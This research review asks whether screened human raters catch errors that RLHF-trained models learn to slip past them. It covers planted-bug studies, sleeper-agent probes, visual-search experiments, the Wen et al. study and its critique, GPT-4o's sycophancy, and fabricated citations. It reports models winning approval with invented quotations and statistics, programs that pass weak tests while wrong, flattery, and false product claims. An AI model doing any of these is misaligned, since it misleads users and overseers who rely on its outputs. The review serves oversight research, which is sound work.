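In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers compared planted bugs with natural ones. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of code. Most of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries.

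For comparison, the researchers collected programming answers that a rater had scored poorly during ordinary ChatGPT work, pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than these natural ones, and more severe on average. However, McAleese and colleagues note that the natural set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught. It excluded the bugs that raters had missed, and an exploit would be among those, so we can't conclude from this comparison that raters who find planted bugs will do even better on natural ones.

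The researchers also found errors that raters had missed by running the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the critic had picked out the answers in the first group. Still, this is encouraging evidence of transfer, because a critic that had practiced mostly on planted bugs in code helped people find errors in other kinds of work.

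Planted bugs also improved training. In automated evaluations, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both sets of bugs. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no particular bug to refer to.

However, the training also narrowed what the critic reported. Compared with ordinary ChatGPT, the basic version of CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A search procedure that produced longer critiques improved results on both sets, so the critic may have been able to find some of the errors it left out.

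The critics failed on a harder test. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct, without running the code, and the critiques didn't help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs in the wrong ones. CriticGPT's scores are too old to show what current models can find. The more lasting lesson is that practice on planted errors improved performance on natural ones overall but left gaps where the planted set had few examples.

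### A detector that worked on a planted flaw

Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on an automatic detector. They started from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. A hidden switch of this kind is known as a backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had built a probe for it, which is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. The probe works as follows:

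1. Record the activations for two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when someone asks if it is a helpful AI.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction.
3. Score each new program by how far its activations point in that direction.

The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half:

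$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{bad}} > \text{score}_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{score}_{\text{bad}} = \text{score}_{\text{good}})$$

A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe reached 99.3% on the sleeper agent.

Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by training a small neural network on the activations, and they reported the best result from many settings. This probe also worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF to write programs.

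They conclude that a flaw that arises in ordinary training can be inherently different from one that somebody has induced. One possible reason is that the trigger switches a backdoored model between two modes of behavior, which gives a probe a large internal difference to detect. A policy that has drifted toward programs that pass simple tests may process its right and wrong programs in much the same way. The dispute over the RLHF training run affects this result too, because it concerns the same model, and the result comes from a probe rather than a human rater. Still, the probe's score on the planted flaw gave no warning of how it would do on the other model.

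### Workers learn the mix

Feedback on known-answer items is supposed to teach workers, and Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested what else they learn from it. Their 255 workers judged whether product search results matched what the customer probably wanted. An iPhone case, for example, did not match a search for "iphone". Each worker first had to get through 20 practice results. After that, every 20 real questions came with five hidden test questions, and workers who missed one got the usual explanation.

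The researchers randomly split the workers into five groups and gave each group practice and test questions with a different mix of answers. All the groups did the same real work, and the right answer was "Not Matching" for 82.7% of it.

| "Not Matching" share of practice and test questions | Average worker's accuracy | Share of "Not Matching" results that workers recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
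| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Workers recognized more of the "Not Matching" results in the real work when that had been the right answer more often in practice. Individual accuracy was highest when the practice mix matched the real one. But someone who answered "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.7%, better than the average worker in any group. A majority vote of five workers was most accurate in the 47% group, where it scored 87.7%, compared with 85% in the 84% group. Le and colleagues recommend practice questions that don't favor any one answer, because workers who expect a certain answer are more likely to miss exceptions.

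The evidence is fairly thin. Only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the practice stage, and the share of completely irrelevant results also differed between groups. Some workers may have remembered earlier versions of the job, in which most results matched. More importantly, the experiment varied the mix of answers, not the mix of error types. Its results make it plausible that a rater who has seen only four kinds of bug in test items will come to expect those four, but they don't show how much worse that rater would be at finding a fifth.

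### Radiologists and the gorilla

Medical research comes closer to that question. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules (abnormal growths), and inserted into the last set a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training missed it too. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review this experiment and 13 other papers on the failure to notice unexpected things in plain view. They warn that many of the samples were small, and that researchers often didn't explain how they decided whether someone had noticed.

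Unlike a gorilla, the unexpected findings that Williams and colleagues used would matter to a patient. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in chest scans, and the last scan also showed a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% the lymph nodes, according to the study's abstract, which Physician's Weekly reprints. Hults and colleagues note that the researchers had given the second group a list of possible findings, so they knew to look for both.

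So a list can work very well for the errors it names, and developers should tell raters about the exploits they know of. A novel exploit is more like the mass in the first experiment, which was large and important but which nobody had been asked to look for.

According to the abstract, neither experience nor success at finding nodules predicted who would miss the unexpected findings. Success at finding nodules corresponds to a known-answer score, so this counts against the idea that people who do well on listed errors will also do well on unlisted ones. But the study included only 50 radiologists and could easily have missed a modest connection. Hults and colleagues cite a larger analysis of 74 samples from 38 articles, which found little relation between standard tests of mental ability and noticing unexpected objects. Knowing the field may help more in some settings. In a simulated traffic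 stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees.

### When the target is rare

A novel exploit may also be rare at first, and people miss rare things more often even when they know exactly what to look for. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled the miss rate. This is partly because people stop looking sooner. A review by Donnelly and colleagues, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Targets are rarer in real screening than in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

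In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, which Chen and Howe summarize, planting more targets as decoys helped people find rare targets in the same category but not in a different one. When people were looking for any kind of tool, frequently seeing one tool made them better at finding another that was rare. But when they were looking for guns and water bottles, putting a bottle in 44% of the images did not reduce the miss rate for a gun that appeared in 1%.

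Wolfe and colleagues had more success with bursts of planted targets. People searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target. Between these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told people after each image whether they had been right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

Psychologists separate these two effects with a measure of sensitivity. Let $H$ be the share of targets that a person reports and $F$ the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report one. If $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

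$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling the two apart. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything raises both $H$ and $F$, and $d'$ can stay the same. For example, a rater who catches 70% of wrong programs and wrongly rejects 2.3% of right ones has a $d'$ of about 2.5, and so does one who catches 84% and wrongly rejects 6.4%. A developer might still prefer the second rater if approving a wrong program does more harm than rejecting a right one.

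Chen and Howe hoped that planting targets would improve breast screening. They had volunteers search for faint letters in one experiment and blurry ovals resembling tumors in a second. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. In the second experiment, the planted targets increased both hits and false alarms compared with having two people check every image, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their groups were small, with 14 initial observers in each experiment. Two studies they cite, one with cytologists and one with airport screeners, found that bursts of targets improved sensitivity.

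*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unlisted targets. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials, each with a T and feedback, led students to find more of the T's in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students hadn't just become more willing to answer yes.

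The second experiment had two rare targets, T and O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted trials contained each. The benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the planted trials. Eye tracking in a third experiment helps explain why. Planted trials drew people's attention toward shapes that shared features with the target they had often seen, but did not make people inspect more of each display. A fourth experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and not from the feedback alone. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help only when they closely resemble the real ones.

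How closely the planted errors must resemble the unlisted ones probably depends on the task. In Wolfe's burst experiment, the planted guns and knives were different examples from the ones in the ordinary trials, and the method still worked. In the programming example, practice on one off-by-one loop should help raters with another, but probably not with a program that fails only on large inputs.

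### Fake threats at the airport

Airports use something much like known-answer items. Their threat image projection systems insert stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. When a screener reports one, the system reveals that it was fake. Many countries require the practice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that it makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also identifies weak performers. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls too low must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

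At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. The researchers had 51 of the airport's screeners rate 600 of the images for realism. After correcting for the sampling, they estimated that 34% of projected images looked unrealistic. Some fake threats seemed to pass through other objects or lay at odd angles. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images where the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it was inside a bag.

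Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should generally be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test. Known-answer scores may likewise help developers compare raters but overstate how many real errors those raters would catch.

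*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests. The figure comes from news coverage of tests at US checkpoints, where a failed pat-down also counted as a miss, so it doesn't measure the same skill as the 88%. It does show how far a checkpoint's performance against people trying to get something through can differ from a score on routine test images.

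There is little evidence on whether the fake images help screeners find threats unlike any in the library. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how realistic the images were and did not test this. Becker and colleagues (2026) say the system might directly help screeners find rare threats of any kind, but that airports have mainly used it for training and monitoring. Their laboratory results suggest that it would mostly help screeners find threats similar to those in the library, if it helped at all.

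The mix of threats in the library also affects the hit rate. Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013) found in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* that detection varied greatly between types of threat. Homemade bombs and threats categorized as "others" were the hardest to find. An airport with many guns in its library could therefore report a high hit rate even if its screeners missed most of the bombs.

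### From images to text and code

Searching an image for a T means looking for one known object, whereas a rater has to decide whether a whole program does its job, so any bug is part of the task. Under Hults and colleagues' strict definition, inattentional blindness means missing something unrelated to the task, so a rater who overlooks a strange bug doesn't qualify. The instruction to judge correctness is closer to the broad search that worked so well for the second group of radiologists, although they also had a list.

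A rater can also find an unfamiliar bug by running the program on unusual inputs, whereas a radiologist can't test a scan this way. Rarity also affects the two tasks differently, because half of a policy's programs may be wrong even when a particular kind of bug is very uncommon, which gives the rater good reason to stay alert. A rater who finds one bug can reject the program without finding the others.

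These differences make it likely that raters transfer their skills better than people searching for letters. But readers also miss things. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians 12 minutes to read four written radiology reports and note anything abnormal. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong there. For some physicians it was a line from the television show *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the others it was a normal finding from an eye examination, inserted in a description of bones, and only 21.7% noticed it. In a pilot test, colleagues who knew a sentence had been inserted found it readily.

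The physicians did not have to report odd sentences, so some may have noticed one without mentioning it. The gap between 75% and 21.7% still matters for how developers write test items. An attention check with obvious nonsense resembles the television quote, but an exploit that survives training is more likely to resemble the eye examination, which was ordinary medical language in the wrong place.

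None of these studies trained people on one list of errors in text or code and then tested them on a kind that wasn't on it. In a simple experiment, two groups of raters could practice on the same number of wrong programs, one group with four kinds of bug and the other with eight, and then both judge programs with a ninth kind. If the second group did better, it would be worth paying for more variety in planted errors even when nobody knows what the next exploit will be. But a researcher would have to choose the ninth kind of bug, and raters might find it easier to spot than the errors that survive training.

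## Have trained models got past raters who had been screened?

The human study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Screened raters approved more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the same models before that training. A later critique found serious faults in how the researchers had trained some of those models. Most of the other evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own training runs, which rarely include the raters' scores on any check.

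### The human study

The study had two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluator saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the evaluator had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own. People working without a time limit had supplied the answer keys, with three to five readers for each question and an average of 34 tests for each program.

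Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and had each of them judge ten arguments as practice. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who went along with the model's argument, and kept 35. They used a similar trial to cut the programmers from 20 to ten. To encourage accuracy, they paid readers $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. A fully confident programmer earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong.

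The researchers trained two models for reading and one for programming. They trained one reading model with a "task-specific" reward model, which imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other with a "general" reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

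| Task | False-positive rate, before and after | All outputs misjudged, before and after | Evaluators who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 90% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

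Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates using only problems that both the starting model and the trained model had got wrong. Harder problems therefore can't explain the increase, because only the wrong answers were different. Known-answer items taken from the starting model's wrong programs would have overstated how well the evaluators could check the trained model. The evaluators would have caught about 70% of those items, but they caught only 52% of the trained model's wrong programs.

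An audit of the evaluators' effort would have found nothing wrong. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models. On the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 for the other model) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The programming result is less certain than the reading result because it comes from ten evaluators. The sample probably included about 100 problems that both models got wrong. If each program was judged once, a rough 95% range for the increase in the false-positive rate is 5 to 32 percentage points. A test of whether the ten evaluators' error rates had risen gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, compared with 0.003 for both reading models.

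### How the wrong answers got through

On the reading questions, the starting model often made mistakes that were easy to spot. In one example, it began by defending answer A and ended up defending answer B. The trained models argued more consistently, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. One invented a quotation full of statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

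On the programming problems, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a line. The starting model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and evaluators easily spotted this. The trained model's program included that check and was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that evaluators wrote for it.

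### How good were these evaluators?

The screening removed people who didn't try or couldn't do the job at all, but it didn't show that the rest were good at it. With only ten practice items, even a rater who rejected ten wrong outputs out of ten could have a true miss rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation that gave 5% for sixty items.

The results from before training suggest that many of the evaluators were fairly weak. They misjudged 31.3% of the starting model's programs, for an average accuracy just under 69%. CrowdFlower required workers to stay above 70%, so an average evaluator would have narrowly failed if these programs had been the test items. Readers did worse, at 57 to 59% accuracy on two-option questions. Known-answer items are usually easier than these programs and questions, so the same people might well have passed an ordinary test.

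The study shows that attentive, reasonably qualified people became worse at catching errors, but it doesn't show that people with excellent known-answer scores would have too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so more skilled programmers might have caught many of the bad programs.

### The faults in the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran this work as a first step toward building on it. In their critique on ICLR Blogposts, they report that their trained reading models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B 88.5% of the time, which the original researchers hadn't known. This led the critics to look more closely at the code.

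They found two major problems with the reading task:

- The code cut each passage down to its first few hundred tokens before the policy saw it. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and for 86 to 88% of them the answer was no.
- The reward model never saw the passage at all. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, and had to score the argument without any way to check it.

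Under these conditions the policy usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. In a normal pipeline, a policy that can find the right answer has much less to gain from an exploit, because honest attempts earn approval too.

The critics then corrected the setup for the model trained with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, so they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50% during training. In the corrected run, it rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

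This is strong evidence that the original reading result doesn't describe ordinary RLHF. It is less clear which correction made the difference. When the critics brought back the shortened passages but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell didn't return. In their summary, the critics attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but the change of model or instructions must have mattered too, and they didn't test these separately. Their definition of reward hacking is also fairly narrow. It excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy stays flat, even though the policy is still winning approval without quality.

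The critics acknowledge that they corrected only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and that they didn't repeat the human study. They see no reason why the other reading model would be unaffected, since its reward model didn't receive the passage either. They are more cautious about programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They think this could explain part of the result, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

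### The reply, and what survives

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They described the work as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers give a particular fault in order to study it. They had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and in their view a reward that can be exploited doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They also argued that withholding the passage was realistic, because hurried raters can't check a long article either, and that popular training software commonly cuts off text.

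The point about hurried raters has some merit, since a reward model trained on the judgments of people who barely looked at the source may well learn to reward confident arguments. But it doesn't explain why the policy should be missing the text. A company that wants a model to answer questions about a document will normally give it the document. The critics also note that the paper didn't mention these choices and presented its training as standard practice. The reply cites earlier research as a precedent, but judges in that research had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

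Wen and colleagues ran one control that bears on the dispute. They trained models on true correctness instead of an imperfect reward, and had evaluators judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect reward. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the outputs misleading. The researchers also took the result as a sign that their training code worked. But the control doesn't answer the critics on the reading task, because an answer key can reward the right choice without access to the passage, which a reward model can't do.

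The human measurements still hold despite the critique. Screened evaluators approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from models that mostly had no means of knowing the right ones, even though the evaluators had the passage in front of them. The dispute is about how such models arise, and therefore how often a developer would encounter one. It matters less to whether rater checks would reveal the problem. If a company made the same mistakes in its own code, its raters would work as hard as ever and approve more outputs, so training would appear to be going well.

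The evidence doesn't support the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect on reading questions, and the sizes of the reading increases aren't a guide to what happens in practice. The programming result is better supported, but the evidence for it is still limited to one small model, ten evaluators, and a reward that the researchers designed to imitate people's habits.

### A robot hand and two generations of summaries

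The robot hand from OpenAI's 2017 work, which only seemed to grasp an object, is a much simpler case. More careful raters might not have helped, because a flat image gave little information about depth until the researchers added visual cues. Known-answer items could have revealed the weakness beforehand only if someone had thought to include one showing a hand lined up with the object but not touching it.

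OpenAI's early work on summaries is more informative because the researchers measured how well raters agreed with them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the original and skipped irrelevant introductions.

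Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that the models were exploiting a shortcut. The raters had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. Some raters also seemed to check for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described this as a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and how the raters had judged the summaries. The raters had considered the earlier summaries high-quality, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. For the new project, the researchers therefore supervised their raters much more closely, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room, sending them regular feedback, and monitoring throughout how often the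 raters agreed with them.

The two projects' agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing at random gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The numbers in brackets are corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Researchers with each other | Raters with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, continuing a text in a positive tone (4 options) | about 60% (corrected: 0.47) | 38% (0.17) |
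| 2019, summarizing Reddit posts (4 options) | about 60% (0.47) | 46% (0.28) |
| 2020, summarizing Reddit posts (2 options) | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

The researchers were about as consistent with each other in both years. In 2019 the raters agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other, but by the later year they agreed with them at least as often. The 2019 agreement audit had therefore picked up a real warning sign. It was hard to interpret at the time because the researchers disagreed with each other on about 40% of comparisons and so had no clear answer key. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who had trained it, since that can't show whether the raters' judgments capture what the developers care about.

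Closer supervision seems to have helped. Raters preferred the largest 2020 model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts, and still did about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Length was an obvious possible exploit because the models had learned to write longer summaries. It accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over a model that had only imitated human summaries. Some of that third may be a real improvement, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The new models were also larger and the training method had changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to better raters alone.

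It's also debatable whether copying was an exploit. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and generally agreed with the raters when they checked these judgments by hand. If copying was an exploit, comparing raters with researchers worked because anyone who read a few of the summaries could see the copying.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

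The best-documented failure in a commercial product was an update OpenAI released to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that tried too hard to please people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the model agree with users more.

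Before a release, OpenAI puts a model through several kinds of test. This is how the update did on them:

- **Standard evaluations.** These cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- **Hands-on testing by the company's own experts.** Some of them said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.
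- **A sycophancy evaluation.** OpenAI didn't have one in its release process. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related issues, but none of that work had yet become part of the tests.

OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than the testers' unease and released the model. The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

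OpenAI already knew about sycophancy in 2025, but it still counts as a novel exploit under the definition used here because the company's checks didn't test for it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and its contractors now look for it when they rate conversations. The company also decided that it should be willing to stop a release because of testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good.

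The people who noticed a problem before the release had no specific error to look for. They had spent a lot of time with the model and could tell that something had changed. Such open-ended testing is a useful complement to a fixed list of questions, but the testers' complaint was vague, and many good updates presumably also feel odd to somebody. The problem became clear within days of the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, far more than any test could involve.

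This case is weak evidence about screened raters, though, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data came from ordinary users, who hadn't passed any test and were reacting to answers about their own lives. A paid rater who reads the same flattering reply to a stranger might well find it ridiculous. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also distinguish users from paid raters in their critique. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products, but they don't think this shows how often training on paid raters' judgments produces it.

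*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in an experiment with a shopping assistant that had access to a product's features while the customer could see only the price. Customers asked whether a product had a feature they wanted, and the most welcome answer was a "yes" about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF for user satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

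Liang and colleagues estimated what the assistant "believed" about the feature from the probabilities it gave to different answers. These estimates remained much more accurate than its statements to customers, so the researchers conclude that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, not simply confused. The experiment didn't involve screened raters, but it shows how strong the incentive can be when the people who give approval can't check what they are told. The reward model was in the same position in the disputed reading task.

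### Do models learn to make up sources?

A made-up citation looks like a natural exploit because it makes an answer seem well supported to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and published the hypotheses and methods before querying any model. The main analysis covered three families of open models. Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text, and three later versions: one trained to imitate example answers, one also trained on preferences, and the finished model.

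All twelve models answered 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none. On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished models.

That increase doesn't show that models learned to fabricate because it won approval. Most of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Base models also had far fewer opportunities to make up a citation, because only 5 to 21% of their answers contained one, compared with 76 to 84% for the finished models.

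Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would increase most on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest. The main analysis did not find this, but it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models to the sample raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate of models trained beyond the base stage rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain most of the effect. The three original base models fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. A fourth, added later, fabricated more. Naboulsi points out that ordinary instruction-following could explain the increase,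 because a model that has learned to do what the prompt asks will supply two citations even if it can't produce real ones.

To test whether a careless judge would reward this behavior, Naboulsi built a simple model that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names seemed plausible. The finished model's answer scored higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. But when both answers had the same number of citations, their scores were almost always tied. The higher scores therefore came from the number of citations, and the convincing details of the fake ones added almost nothing.

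No human raters judged these answers, so the study can't show whether screened raters would have approved them. A rater who looked up every source should catch many of the fakes, but checking takes time and can be difficult. In one sample, an automatic search of five databases agreed with a person's careful checks only 46% of the time. Adding an AI judge with web access raised agreement to 96%, but in a later sample with more fabrications, the combined system caught only 78% of the fake citations.

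Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". To settle it, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their rewards. For example, one group of raters could look up every citation while another judged the answers as usual.

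## Can the checks be renewed as fast as exploits appear?

Once someone has noticed an exploit, adding it to the known-answer items is fairly easy. For example, a developer can start testing raters on made-up citations without knowing why the model makes them up. The hard part is noticing an exploit before training has made it common. A developer can draw test items from the policy's latest outputs, have experts re-judge approved work, pay people to search for exploits, or test raters on errors that nobody has taught them.

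### Fresh items from the current policy

Each time training produces a new version of the policy, the developer can sample its outputs, have trusted people work out which are right, and replace older known-answer items with these outputs. This keeps the errors in the checks closer to the errors in training. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all the error rates in their survey of automatic verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, even though a verifier's errors change as the policy improves.

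The main cost is expert time, which the developer has to pay for at every refresh. Automating the work can introduce errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote replacement tests for coding tasks, and the new tests rejected the correct solution 61.9% of the time. Fresh items can also leave out an exploit, either because it is still rare or because the experts writing the answer key don't recognize it.

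Collecting new human judgments does not by itself renew the checks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes "iterated online" training, in which researchers at Anthropic used new human judgments to update both the reward model and the policy about once a week. They reported that this improved their data and their models. The method works well against exploits that work only on the reward model, such as repeating rare words, because raters see the new outputs and reject them. But if an exploit also works on the raters, each new batch of judgments adds more approvals of it.

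It has since become common for developers to collect data repeatedly, as Meta's 14 stages for Llama 2 suggest. Developers seem to publish less about how often they renew the tests for their raters than about exploits in the models. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have described efforts to detect and prevent exploits while training models on coding tasks, and to reduce them in released models.

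### Expert audits

In an expert audit, the developer draws a random sample of outputs raters have approved and has experts review it with no time limit. The experts don't need an answer key or a list of errors, so they can find an exploit nobody expected.

Let $p$ be the share of approved outputs that contain the exploit, and $q$ the chance that an expert recognizes it. The chance of finding at least one example among $n$ outputs is $1-(1-pq)^n$. For this to reach 95%, the experts must re-judge

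$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pq)}$$

| Approved outputs with the exploit | Experts always recognize it | Experts recognize it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At an hour per program, 299 programs would take one expert about seven and a half working weeks, and 2,995 would take about a year and a half. At $400 an hour, the rate recruiters advertise to civil rights lawyers, the work would cost about $120,000 for 299 programs and $1.2 million for 2,995.

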